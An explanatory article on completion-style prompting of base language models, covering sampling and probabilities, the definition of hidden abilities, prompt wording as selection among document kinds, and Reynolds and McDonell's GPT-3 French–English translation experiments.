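# Completion-style prompting and the hidden abilities of base language models

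## Base models, completion models and chat models

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict how existing text continues. Companies build most chat products by training a base model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Without that further training, the model continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably answer questions. A skill therefore shows most readily when the prompt looks like the start of a document in which that skill would appear. This is called a completion-style prompt. For instance, a user who wants a French translation might put an English sentence under the heading "English", add the heading "French" below it, and let the model continue.

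Completion-style prompts matter because they have sometimes revealed skills that other prompts did not. In 2021, researchers got better translations from GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, by rewording the prompt. In September 2023, users found that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played strong chess when they gave it a game record to continue. If such cases are common, testing a model by asking it questions in a chat may understate its abilities. But GPT-3 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct are different kinds of model, and the kinds are often confused in discussions of the subject.

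### Prediction, sampling and probability

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) to make that token more probable. This is repeated over a huge number of documents, and the procedure is the same for a recipe, a court ruling and an exam paper. According to OpenAI's *Create completion*, the reference page for its text-continuation interface, a request with no prompt uses the separator that stood between documents in training, so the model generates text as if from the beginning of a new document.

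A program generates text by sampling, which means drawing one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appending it, and running the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent at temperature 1, they have about 78, 20 and 2 percent at temperature 0.5, and about 47, 33 and 19 percent at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable token. OpenAI's interface accepts temperatures from 0 to 2 and offers an alternative setting, top_p, which discards the less probable tokens before the draw. At a top_p of 0.1, the program keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 10 percent of the probability.

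The limit on output length can change a result too. The same interface stops after 16 tokens unless the user asks for more. In OpenAI's guide to it, a request for an ice cream shop's tagline returns exactly 16 tokens, with an opening quotation mark but no closing one, because the output reached the limit. A tester who forgot about the limit could easily mark a model down for answers that were cut off.

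Sampling is one way to examine a model. The other is to read off the probability of a particular answer without waiting for the model to produce it. For an answer of several tokens, this means multiplying:

P(answer) = P(first token, given the prompt) × P(second token, given the prompt and the first token) × …

Suppose a model is completing the prompt "The author of Middlemarch is". It gives "George" a probability of 0.4 and then "Eliot" 0.9, so the right answer has a probability of 0.36. It gives "Jane" 0.5 and then "Austen" 0.98, so "Jane Austen" has a probability of 0.49. At temperature 0 the model always answers "Jane Austen" and scores nothing. At temperature 1 it gives the right answer about a third of the time. Someone who reads the probabilities can see that the right answer was a close second, which they couldn't learn from a single sample.

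Conversely, a model can pass a multiple-choice test even though it would hardly ever write the right answer. Many of these tests compare only the probabilities of the listed options, so a model passes if it gives 3 percent to the right option, 1 percent to each of three wrong ones, and the remaining 94 percent to text that is not an option, such as a further question. A report that a model "got the question right" therefore means little unless the reader knows which of the two methods the tester used. A setting called best_of combines the methods by generating several completions and returning the one with the highest log probability per token (the logarithm turns the product above into a sum, and dividing by the number of tokens allows for length).

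Reading a model's token probabilities requires an interface that exposes them. OpenAI's *Completions* describes the older text interface, which can return the probabilities of alternative tokens at each position, but the *Changelog* entry for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September 2026, rules out log probabilities and custom values of temperature and top_p. An outside tester of that model can only collect answers and count them. With 100 samples, an answer whose true probability is 36 percent will typically come out within about five points of that figure. Collecting that many samples is tolerable for one question but expensive for thousands.

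Two more terms describe what the prompt contains. A zero-shot prompt gives the task with no solved examples; a few-shot prompt puts a small number of them first. "English: cheese. French:" is zero-shot. It becomes few-shot if "English: bread. French: pain." and "English: milk. French: lait." stand before it. For a base model the solved examples are simply earlier lines of the same document, and the most probable next line is one that keeps up the pattern. OpenAI's guide has an illustration in which the text describes dogs as loyal animals and lions as ferocious ones, then breaks off after "Dolphins". The model fills in that they are playful animals. (In this case it could also see a later line about horses, since the interface can insert text in the middle of a document.)

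### Training and interface

People confuse base, completion and chat models because they don't separate how a model was trained from the format of the text it receives.

| Kind of model | Training | What it reads | OpenAI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Next-token prediction only | Raw text | davinci-002 |
| Instruction-tuned model behind a completion interface | Next-token prediction, then training to follow instructions | Raw text | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct |
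| Chat model | Next-token prediction, then training to answer as an assistant | Messages set inside a chat template | gpt-3.5-turbo |

"Completion model" refers to the interface, so it covers the first two rows. "Post-training" means any change to the weights after next-token pretraining, so only the models in the last two rows have had it.

One question shows the difference in what arrives. Suppose a user wants to know who wrote *Middlemarch*.

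| | What the user's program sends | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | `Who wrote Middlemarch?` | `Who wrote Middlemarch?` |
| Templated chat | A list holding one message, with the role "user" and the content `Who wrote Middlemarch?` | *a marker that opens the user's turn*, then `Who wrote Middlemarch?`, then *a marker that closes the turn*, then *a marker that opens the assistant's turn* |

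A chat model still predicts the next token. The template ends the prompt at a point where, throughout the model's post-training, a helpful reply came next. The markers vary between developers, and many templates begin with a system message, which holds standing instructions from whoever runs the service.

When the raw prompt is just "Who wrote Middlemarch?", the continuation depends on the model's weights. An instruction-tuned model will most likely name George Eliot. A base model may do so too, but the text could equally be the first line of a quiz, and then a natural continuation is "Who wrote Bleak House?" A tester who marks that as wrong learns very little about whether the model can name the author. The prompt "The author of Middlemarch is" makes a quiz continuation less likely and works without instruction tuning.

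OpenAI's guide treats the completion and chat formats as nearly interchangeable. It gives a request for a French translation first as a plain prompt and then as a single user message, and calls the two equivalent. The model receives different tokens, however, because the chat template adds markers around the request. The guide also says that the real difference between the interfaces is which models are available through each. A tester who switches interfaces therefore usually changes the weights along with the format, and cannot tell which of them changed the score.

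For example, readers can easily mistake the chess model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, for a base model because it continues raw text, but it isn't one. OpenAI's July 2023 announcement of the model, *GPT-4 API general availability*, describes it as "InstructGPT-style" and trained similarly to text-davinci-003, an earlier instruction-following model, and names babbage-002 and davinci-002 as the new base models. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, also introduces the chess player as instruction-tuned. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, calls it OpenAI's "last remaining completion as opposed to chat model". That description refers to the model's interface, and it is slightly inaccurate because OpenAI had not yet withdrawn the two base models.

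The chess result is therefore direct evidence only about an instruction-tuned model that reads raw text. Applying it to base models assumes that the skill came from pretraining and survived instruction tuning. That seems likely, since instruction tuning is unlikely to teach a model chess. Checking would require running the same prompts on the underlying base model, but OpenAI's announcement does not identify either davinci-002 or babbage-002 as that model. Outsiders also could not send gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct a real templated chat. OpenAI's *gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct* notes that the model worked with the older Completions interface and not with Chat Completions, so they could at most type out an imitation of a chat as raw text.

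### A test for hidden abilities

A reasonable, testable definition is that a model has a hidden ability if the same weights score much higher on a task with one prompt than with the prompts testers first tried, and if the difference appears again on new questions. "Hidden" means that the first prompts didn't reveal the ability, not that the model is concealing it.

Requiring the same weights rules out the most common comparison, between one model that does well as a completion model and another that does badly as a chat model. It also rules out fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. Fine-tuning is a legitimate method of elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance, but if the score rises afterwards, the training may have taught the model the skill.

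The size of the difference matters because small changes of wording often change scores. On a test of 200 questions, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points for a model that gets about half of them right, and 5 points for the difference between two independent runs. A rise from 50 to 54 percent is within that margin, but a rise from 20 to 60 is far outside it. Fresh questions matter because testers search for good prompts. If someone tries a hundred prompts that are all equally good, and their errors are independent, the best will beat the average by nearly nine points through luck, and that advantage will vanish on a new set of questions.

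The first hard case is a lucky sample. If a model guesses blindly among four options and answers each question twenty times, it will pick the right option at least once on 99.7 percent of the questions. A tester who counts only the best attempt will then report a near-perfect score for a model with no skill. Testers can avoid this by scoring the average attempt, or by choosing among attempts with a rule that is fixed in advance and doesn't use the answer key. The best_of setting meets the second condition because it chooses by the model's own probabilities.

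Some rare successes do show an ability. Suppose a model writes a working program in 1 percent of attempts, and automatic tests can reliably identify a working one. In 300 attempts, the model has about a 95 percent chance of writing at least one working program. If blind guessing would almost never produce one, the model has a weak ability to write the program. That ability counts as hidden only if some other prompt raises the success rate substantially.

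The second hard case is a prompt that gives the answer away. If the prompt mentions George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, a correct answer to who wrote *Middlemarch* doesn't show that the model already knew. Leaks can be subtler, as when the correct option is B in every solved example and also in most of the test questions. One safeguard is to fix the wording around the question before seeing the answers and use it unchanged for all the questions. A single paragraph cannot contain the answers to several hundred varied questions, so if it raises the score on all of them, the information must come largely from the weights. A tester can also shuffle the options, or plant a wrong answer in the prompt and see whether the model repeats it.

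The definition does not settle some cases that fall between these. A prompt that spells out the steps of long division contains no answers, but it contains part of the skill. If a model then divides correctly, it has shown that it can follow a written method, but not whether it could divide beforehand. Few-shot prompts have the same problem, since a solved example might teach the model a task or cue an ability it already had.

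### What is still available in late 2026

Most of the models used in the well-known experiments are no longer available or soon won't be. OpenAI opened its Completions interface in June 2020 and labelled it "legacy" in July 2023. It said then that the chat interface already accounted for 97 percent of the use of its GPT models through the API (which lets other companies' programs call the models), and that it had no plans to release new models publicly through the older interface. OpenAI said it preferred chat partly because a structured list of messages separates the user's text from the developer's instructions, which makes it harder for users to insert their own instructions.

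OpenAI's *Deprecations* set 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, babbage-002 and davinci-002. As of late November 2026, OpenAI's *All models* labels the two base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, "Shut down" and has no entry for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The instruct model is also missing from OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns that month, which suggests that it was shut down on schedule. OpenAI's technical reference still listed all three models as valid choices in early November, so a listing there doesn't prove that a model is still available. OpenAI also scheduled completion versions of some chat-era models, such as gpt-4-completions, to shut down on 23 October 2026.

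Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, set earlier retirement dates. It lists babbage-002 and davinci-002 as retired from 27 January 2025, and had planned to retire gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on 11 November 2025. It is therefore probably too late to rerun the chess experiment on the original model.

A developer that openly releases a base model's weights cannot withdraw the copies others have downloaded. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its V4 series in April 2026, offers both DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and the post-trained version, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the post-training first optimised the networks inside each model separately and then improved how they work together. Researchers who run both models on their own machines can give them the same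 raw text, add or remove the chat template, and read the probability of any token. The main obstacle is size. Hugging Face lists the base model at 292 billion parameters (individual weights), far more than an ordinary desktop computer can hold in memory.

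## Writing a prompt as the start of a document

A prompt such as "Who wrote Middlemarch?" rarely makes clear what kind of document it comes from, so a base model's prediction has to account for several kinds. Rewording the prompt changes which documents fit it, and can greatly change the model's answer even though its weights stay the same.

### The mixture formula

Let d stand for a kind of document, such as a translation exercise or a French novel. By a basic law of probability,

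p(answer | prompt) = Σ_d p(d | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, d)

The bar means "given", and Σ_d means adding up the product over every kind of document d. The weight p(d | prompt) is the probability that the prompt belongs to a document of kind d, and p(answer | prompt, d) is the probability that the answer follows the prompt in a document of that kind. The model's output is therefore a mixture in which each kind of document counts in proportion to its weight.

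Suppose a model translates a French sentence correctly with probability 0.8 when it is continuing a translation exercise, and never does so in any other kind of document. If a vague prompt puts a weight of 0.3 on the translation exercise, the probability of a correct translation is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If a clearer format raises the weight to 0.95, the probability becomes 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The model's skill at the exercise is 0.8 in both cases, so even a format that raised the weight to its maximum of 1 could not raise the probability above 0.8.

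A tester who sees only the score of 24 percent can't tell this model from a much worse translator that attempts the task every time, but one who reads the outputs can. In 1,000 continuations of the vague prompt, about 300 would be attempts at translation, and about 240 of those would be correct. Sorting outputs like this also gives the formula a definite meaning for any model, because the weight on a kind of document is then the share of continuations of that kind, whatever happens inside the network.

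Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, similarly recommended reporting benchmark scores both with and without the cases in which a model never attempted the task. They had seen many such cases when they tested GPT-3 with OpenAI's zero-shot translation prompt. Sometimes the model continued with another French sentence, and sometimes it produced blanks or underscores, as if for a student to fill in.

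Temperature 0 can exaggerate the effect of wording because the model always picks the likeliest word. Suppose that after the vague prompt, the likeliest French word has a probability of 0.30 and the right English word has 0.24. The model gives the French word every time and scores zero on that question. With the clearer format, the English word has a probability of 0.76, so the model is right every time. A tester could easily mistake this change for a new skill.

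Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, determines how distinctive the added wording must be. A weight of 0.3 means odds of 3 to 7 in favour of the translation exercise, and a weight of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. That is an increase by a factor of about 44, so the added wording must be about 44 times as common in translation exercises as in the other documents that fit the vague prompt. Labels such as "French:" and "English:" could plausibly be that distinctive. Adding a full stop would barely change the odds, because full stops are about equally common in all of these documents.

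The mixture describes the probabilities before the model has produced anything. Once the program draws an English word and adds it to the text, the translation exercise becomes far more probable than the French novel. Each output therefore tends to become one kind of document, but repeated runs of the same prompt can produce very different documents. Reynolds and McDonell compare GPT-3's output to a "superposition of authors". They warn against asking how one particular person would continue a prompt, because the model's probabilities cover the ways any person might continue it.

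### Ruling out unwanted continuations

Reynolds and McDonell conclude that a good prompt must fit the continuation the user wants and should also be inconsistent with continuations the user doesn't want. People tend to check only whether a prompt fits the continuation they want, because they already know what they meant by it.

One example prompt starts with the instruction "Translate French to English:" followed on the same line by an odd French sentence that begins "Mon corps est un transformateur de soi" ("My body is a transformer of the self"). The model's most common failure is to add another French sentence, which is a reasonable continuation because nothing in the prompt shows that the French passage has ended.

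Adding a new line after the French sentence makes English more likely to come next. But passages often run over several lines, so the next line could still be French. Changing the instruction to "Translate this French sentence to English" helps further, because it implies there is only one sentence to translate. Quotation marks around the sentence show where it ends. Even then, the quoted words could be part of a longer French dialogue.

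The most reliable repair is to change the layout:

```
French: Mon corps est un transformateur de soi […]
English:
```

After the label "English:", another French sentence would be out of place. Reynolds and McDonell call this the "simple colon" format. They also tried a prompt that ends "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:", which a translation would also complete. They claim that any reasonable continuation of either prompt is the desired one, which is slightly too strong, since a school worksheet could also have "English:" followed by a blank. They measured translation quality for the two final formats but did not report how often each of the smaller repairs worked, so the order of the repairs is based on their experience with GPT-3 and the plausibility of the explanation.

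### Naming, demonstration and character

Reynolds and McDonell describe three ways to specify a task. The most direct is to name it, as in "translate" or a request to rephrase a paragraph for a young child. They also count the simple colon format as naming, even though it omits the word "translate", because its labels identify the task without explaining how to do it or giving a solved example.

Demonstration, or few-shot prompting, suits tasks that are awkward to describe, such as converting dates to an unusual format. A user could write "3 May 1921 = 1921/May/03" and "9 June 1840 = 1840/June/09", then give a new date and an equals sign. A break in the pattern is quite possible after one such line but unlikely after twenty. The translation scores help to show whether the examples also teach the model something.

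A prompt can also specify a task by invoking a familiar character or situation, which Reynolds and McDonell call a "memetic proxy". Suppose a user wants GPT-3 to explain things simply and point out mistakes. They say a direct instruction may produce a comic dialogue in which the user is always wrong and the other speaker becomes more and more exasperated. They think a conversation between a teacher and a student is more reliable, since readers already expect a teacher to be patient and to correct errors. However, a character also brings traits the user did not ask for. If a prompt puts a moral question to Gandhi, for instance, his other views will shape the answer.

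The three methods can be combined. The "masterful translator" prompt names the task and invokes a character who is good at it. In the mixture formula, naming the task mainly raises the weight on the right kind of document. A skilled character may also raise the probability of a correct answer within that kind of document, since a professional's translations usually contain fewer mistakes than a beginner's.

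These ideas came largely from GPT-3's early users, who shared them on blogs and social media. Reynolds and McDonell credit the writer Gwern Branwen with the most comprehensive survey of what the model could do. Branwen, who began experimenting with GPT-3 in June 2020, advised users to imagine that a person had already written the text they wanted and to consider how it would begin. For example, a user who wanted a passage summarized simply could introduce it by writing that a second grader had asked what it meant.

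Branwen's failures illustrate the mixture. When he asked for literary parodies, GPT-3 kept starting one and then switching to one-line reviews of famous novels, or to fan fiction with a self-indulgent preface. He solved the problem by writing the first two or three sentences of a parody himself. Another of his prompts introduced classic poems rewritten by an artificial intelligence. GPT-3 produced poems, then added explanations of neural networks and remarks from researchers on why such systems could never be creative. A web page with that introduction might well continue the same way.

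Arram Sabeti tested the effect of an implied author more directly in *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020). He made up a story title, "They Come From The Earth", and an author's name, and changed only the line above them. The first version called the text "an award winning short story", the second called it "a short story", and the third said "I wrote this short story plz enjoy". A fourth presented the story as coming from a particular source. Sabeti published the first five stories from each version. He had predicted which openings would produce better writing, and he judged that the results matched his predictions. One of the "award winning" stories compares a crowd watching a ship to "pilgrims at an altar", while one of the "plz enjoy" stories opens with a claim, in clumsy English, that it is true.

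This evidence is suggestive but weak, because there were only five stories per opening and Sabeti rated them himself, knowing which opening had produced each one. A firmer finding is that 4 of his 24 attempts produced something other than a story, such as a summary or a copyright notice. Even a prompt that announced a short story, with a title and an author, left roughly a one-in-six chance of getting another kind of text. Player ratings at the top of a chess record may work like the words "award winning", by indicating how skilled the people in the document are.

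### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, turned the mixture idea into a mathematical theory. In-context learning is the improvement that a model shows when its prompt contains solved examples, with no change to its weights. Their central equation has the same form as the mixture formula, with "concepts" in place of kinds of document and an integral in place of the sum:

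p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

A concept is whatever stays constant through a document and shapes its text. One example is the Wikipedia biography, which usually gives a person's name, nationality and occupation, in that order. To predict such pages well, a model has to infer from the early sentences that the text is a biography. The three-line prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was" relies on this kind of inference, and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

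However, an ordinary biography doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The joins between examples are unnatural, which might point towards the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the examples can outweigh the joins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right concept starts at odds of 1 to 100 against a rival, and that each example is three times as probable under the right concept. If the joins favour neither concept, the odds are 243 to 100 after five examples and about 590 to 1 after ten. If each join favours the rival by a factor of two, the odds still grow by half with every example, but it takes twelve examples for the right concept to become more probable than the rival. If each join favours the rival by a factor of four, every added example lowers the odds of the right concept.

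The theorem compares the average evidence within an example, measured by the logarithm of the probability ratio, with an upper bound on the misleading evidence from the joins. If the evidence within examples exceeds that bound for every rival concept, the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows. Longer examples help because they contain more natural text per join.

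To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial documents generated from five concepts, each a hidden Markov model (a random process that moves between unseen states and emits tokens). The training set had 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but it stayed flat when the training text contained only one concept. In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from concepts absent from training. This last result supports the idea that a prompt can select among concepts the network has learned but can't supply a new one, at least in networks this small.

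Some of the messier results resemble those from GPT-3. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percent. In some settings a prompt with no examples beat a prompt with a few, although accuracy could recover with more examples. Xie and colleagues suggest that the prompt's unfamiliar structure interfered with the model's predictions at first.

The proof idealises real language models in several ways. It assumes that the network has learned the probabilities of its training text exactly, that a mixture of hidden Markov models generated this text, and that the prompt's concept is in the mixture. It also assumes that the separator between examples, such as a new line, is not much more common under one concept than another. Completion-style prompts, however, often depend on text such as "English:", which is useful because it is more common in some documents than in others.

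The assumption of an exact fit matters most, and the paper's experiments show why. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 12-layer transformer (the type of network behind GPT-3) and an LSTM (an older type) predicted ordinary documents almost equally well, but the transformer got 81 percent of the in-context questions right and the LSTM 96 percent. Prompts made of joined examples are very rare in the training text, so a network can predict that text well on average and still handle such prompts badly. Real models, too, may predict ordinary documents well but use the clues in a prompt badly.

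Later theory has kept the same basic idea. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) analyses a simplified world where each document has one topic, which determines how often each word appears. The best possible predictor in this world is again a mixture, weighted by how well each topic explains the word counts so far. The context needed to identify the topic grows only with the logarithm of the number of topics, so going from a thousand topics to a million roughly doubles it. This may help explain how a line or two can single out one kind of document among very many. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the equation to large language models, and *Stories in Space* (2026) extends the approach to stories, where readers must track things like the writer's intent.

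Other researchers dispute that large models are Bayesian. One test uses the martingale property. If a model predicts heads with 60 percent probability, a tester can sample a toss from that prediction, add it to the prompt and get a new prediction. Over many repetitions, the new predictions should still average 60 percent. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes earlier research in which language models violated this property. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that language models generally break Bayes' rule when they update beliefs on evidence in the prompt.

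These findings are compatible with the mixture formula, because sorting a model's continuations by kind gives a set of weights whether or not they obey Bayes' rule. But the findings cast doubt on exact predictions of how far a given label should move the weights. The factor of 44 in the translation example estimates the size of the effect for an ideal predictor, and a real model could need more or less evidence.

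### Evidence from inside the models

If a prompt's wording works by changing what kind of document the text appears to be, the model's internal activity should contain information about that kind. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) looked for information about genre in Mistral-7B, an openly released model. They gave the model texts of different genres, recorded its activations (the numbers the network computes as it reads), and trained simple classifiers to predict the genre from them. The best F1 scores, which penalise both missed texts and wrongly labelled ones, were 98 percent on one dataset and 71 percent on the other. Scores were consistently higher than on a control task.

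*Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (2025) reports a related pattern for subject areas. Activations differed with the input's subject area, and fine-tuning left these differences largely unchanged, which suggests that they came from pretraining. Neither result proves that the models use this information to choose the next token. Genre and subject are often obvious from the vocabulary, so a classifier might recover them from almost any accurate record of the words.

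In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), researchers trained some models on artificial-language documents with descriptive labels and others on documents without them. They then tested whether a classifier could recover the label from a model's activations when the prompt left it out. With short prompts, this worked only for the models trained without labels, but with longer prompts it worked for both. This is probably because models trained with labels didn't need to learn how to identify a document from its opening words. Ordinary pretraining text has no consistent labels of this kind, so training on it should favour models that can work from a short prompt.

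In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers put each document's web address in front of it for most of pretraining, then removed the addresses in the final stage. Adding a suitable address or similar label to the prompt afterwards improved performance on tasks and could reduce harmful output. This shows that a cue about a document's source can change what a model does. However, training had made the cue unusually consistent, and the effect could be weaker in a model that saw web addresses only where they happened to occur.

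Authorship is harder to study than genre because a model may have memorised the text. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) asked the base version of Llama-3-8B to say who wrote literary excerpts. It answered correctly for 33 percent of the excerpts in one dataset and 42 percent in another. The researchers interpreted this mainly as memorisation, but noted that a model could also succeed by matching a passage to an author's style. A cleaner test would use unpublished writing by known authors.

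Another approach is to ask only whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In *Represented but misread* (2026), researchers put this question in German to base models as raw text, and to post-trained models both as raw text and inside a chat template. They compared the probabilities of the two possible answers, averaging over both orders of the options. They excluded a condition from their main comparisons if the two probabilities summed to less than 30 percent. This check helps keep a prompt's failure to set up the task from being mistaken for a model's lack of knowledge.

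The idea of many possible authors also appears in a theory of chat models. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. In the mixture formula, post-training would move most of the weight to a single author, even on prompts that a base model would continue in many voices.

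## Zero-shot and few-shot prompts: learning a task or locating it

Solved examples usually raise a base model's score on a task. They might teach the model something about the task or only make clear which task the user wants. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) left this question open in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3. They intended terms such as "few-shot" to cover both a model that learns a new task from the prompt and a model that recognises a pattern it saw in training.

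Reynolds and McDonell thought the examples in a prompt mostly help GPT-3 find a task it already learned in training, which they called task location. They objected to what they called the common reading of the title "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", that GPT-3 learns tasks from those examples. As evidence, they cited a French-to-English translation test in which prompts with no examples sometimes beat a prompt with ten.

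### The translation experiment

Reynolds and McDonell tested Babbage and Curie, two GPT-3 base models that OpenAI offered through its API. The test set was WMT'14 French–English, a standard collection of 3,003 French sentences with English reference translations. They tested only this task because they were short of time and money.

They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences the output shares with the reference translation:

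BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the output that also appear in the reference, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to four-word sequences. B, a penalty for short output, equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output.

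Suppose the reference is "The cat is sleeping on the chair" and the model writes "The cat is asleep on the chair". The output matches 6 of 7 words, 4 of 6 word pairs, 2 of 5 three-word sequences and none of the 4 four-word sequences, so its BLEU score is zero, even though the translation is fine. Scoring programs therefore add up the matches over the whole test set before computing the fraction that match at each length. The resulting score is useful for comparing two prompts on the same sentences, but it doesn't distinguish bad translations from outputs that aren't translations at all.

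With one solved example, the "simple colon" prompt looks like this:

```
French: Le train est en retard.
English: The train is late.

French: Le chat dort sur la chaise.
English:
```

The zero-shot version has only the last two lines. The "master translator" prompt has no solved examples:

```
A French phrase is provided: Le chat dort sur la chaise.
The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:
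```

Reynolds and McDonell also reran OpenAI's own prompts, following the GPT-3 paper's specifications. API limits prevented them from including 64 examples in a prompt, so they used ten.

| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's prompt, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's prompt, rerun | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's prompt, rerun | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
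| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |
| OpenAI's published score | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| OpenAI's published score | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| OpenAI's published score | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |

The published scores are for GPT-3 models with 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Reynolds and McDonell assumed that these were Babbage and Curie, but OpenAI had not confirmed this.

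### What the scores compare

Reynolds and McDonell's most emphasised result is that the colon prompt with no examples beat OpenAI's prompt with ten. It did so by 5.4 points on Curie but lost by 1.6 points on Babbage, where the master translator prompt narrowly beat OpenAI's. OpenAI's published 64-example scores are the highest for both models.

The comparison also changes both the format and the number of examples. The effect of adding examples depends heavily on the format. Going from zero to ten examples in OpenAI's prompt added 9.2 points on both models, but doing the same in the colon prompt added only 0.6 and 0.1 points. Reynolds and McDonell give no margins of error, and differences that small are best treated as ties.

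With no examples, switching from OpenAI's prompt to the colon prompt added 7.6 BLEU points on Babbage and 14.6 on Curie. With ten examples, the switch made little difference on Babbage but still added 5.5 points on Curie. The Curie result is a little hard to explain on the task-location view, since ten translated sentences should leave hardly any doubt about the task. Perhaps OpenAI's format caused some other problem, such as extra text after the translation, which would lower the BLEU score.

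The models were probably smaller than Reynolds and McDonell thought. The research group EleutherAI ran OpenAI's API models on several benchmarks and compared the results with those in the GPT-3 paper. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, Babbage scored 54.5 percent and the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 54.7. Curie scored 68.5 percent, closer to the 6.7-billion model's 67.4 than to the 13-billion model's 70.9. EleutherAI called this evidence suggestive rather than ironclad. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, quotes an OpenAI page that gives nearly the same matches between API models and GPT-3 sizes.

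With the corrected sizes, Curie should be compared with the published scores for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, which the table lists under Babbage. Curie's zero-shot score of 33.3 with the colon prompt is then above the published one-example score of 31.6 and 3.1 points below the 64-example score of 36.4, a better result than the original table suggests. The table has no published scores for a model of Babbage's size, which would explain why Babbage's one-example rerun came out almost ten points below the score listed for it. But Curie's one-example rerun is still 7.5 points below the published score for a model of its likely size. Reynolds and McDonell suggested that OpenAI might have changed the API, or that the original test used settings they didn't know about.

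*Cedille* (2022), another group's paper on a French language model, used a different prompt on the same test set and reports zero-shot scores of 24.6 for Babbage and 27.2 for Curie. So Curie's zero-shot score was about 19, 27 or 33, depending on the prompt. If the weights behind the API stayed the same, the increase from 18.7 to 33.3 is a clear case of a hidden ability. The higher-scoring prompt had the same wording for every sentence and contained no translations that could leak an answer.

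### The argument for task location

The argument has three steps:

1. A few examples cannot teach a model French.
2. A prompt with no examples does as well as a prompt with examples.
3. Therefore the examples mainly identify the task.

The claim that a few examples can't teach French is the easiest to defend. Brown and colleagues describe their 64 translated sentences as a page or two of text, which can contain only a fraction of the vocabulary in 3,003 test sentences. The same reasoning applies to factual questions. GPT-3's accuracy on the Natural Questions dataset rose from 14.6 percent with no examples to 29.9 percent with many, although the answer to one question seldom helps with another. They suggest that the questions were unlike the model's training text, and that the examples helped it adapt to them.

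The best evidence comes from an OpenAI study, *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Generative Language Models Only* (Han, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2021). The researchers first asked GPT-3 for translations with a zero-shot prompt, then ran the test again with some of these translations in the prompt as solved examples, three at a time. The French-to-English score rose from 25.5 to 31.8. GPT-3 had written those translations itself, so they could hardly have taught it any French.

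Smaller models gained even more. A 760-million-parameter model went from 8.1 to 21.8 with its own zero-shot translations as examples, even though most of them must have been poor. Human translations were no better as examples. They gave this model a score of about 20, and a 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 23.0 with human translations and 24.0 with its own. Without examples, the 760-million model scored below a model half its size, which got 13.9, but when both had examples it was five points ahead. The zero-shot prompt had apparently hidden much of the larger model's skill.

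However, examples can supply information other than vocabulary or the name of the task. They might indicate that the translations should be literal, use British spelling or keep the original punctuation, all of which can affect a BLEU score. A model can pick up these conventions from the prompt without learning any French.

The claim that a zero-shot prompt does equally well has weaker support. It holds for the colon format with up to ten examples, on one task and two fairly small models. Reynolds and McDonell say that simple formatting changes could improve many of the GPT-3 paper's worst zero-shot prompts, particularly for question answering, but give no scores. They also had no result of their own with 64 examples. The three-point gap between Curie's colon score and the published 64-example score could come from a difference in the API, the conventions that examples convey, or some actual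 learning.

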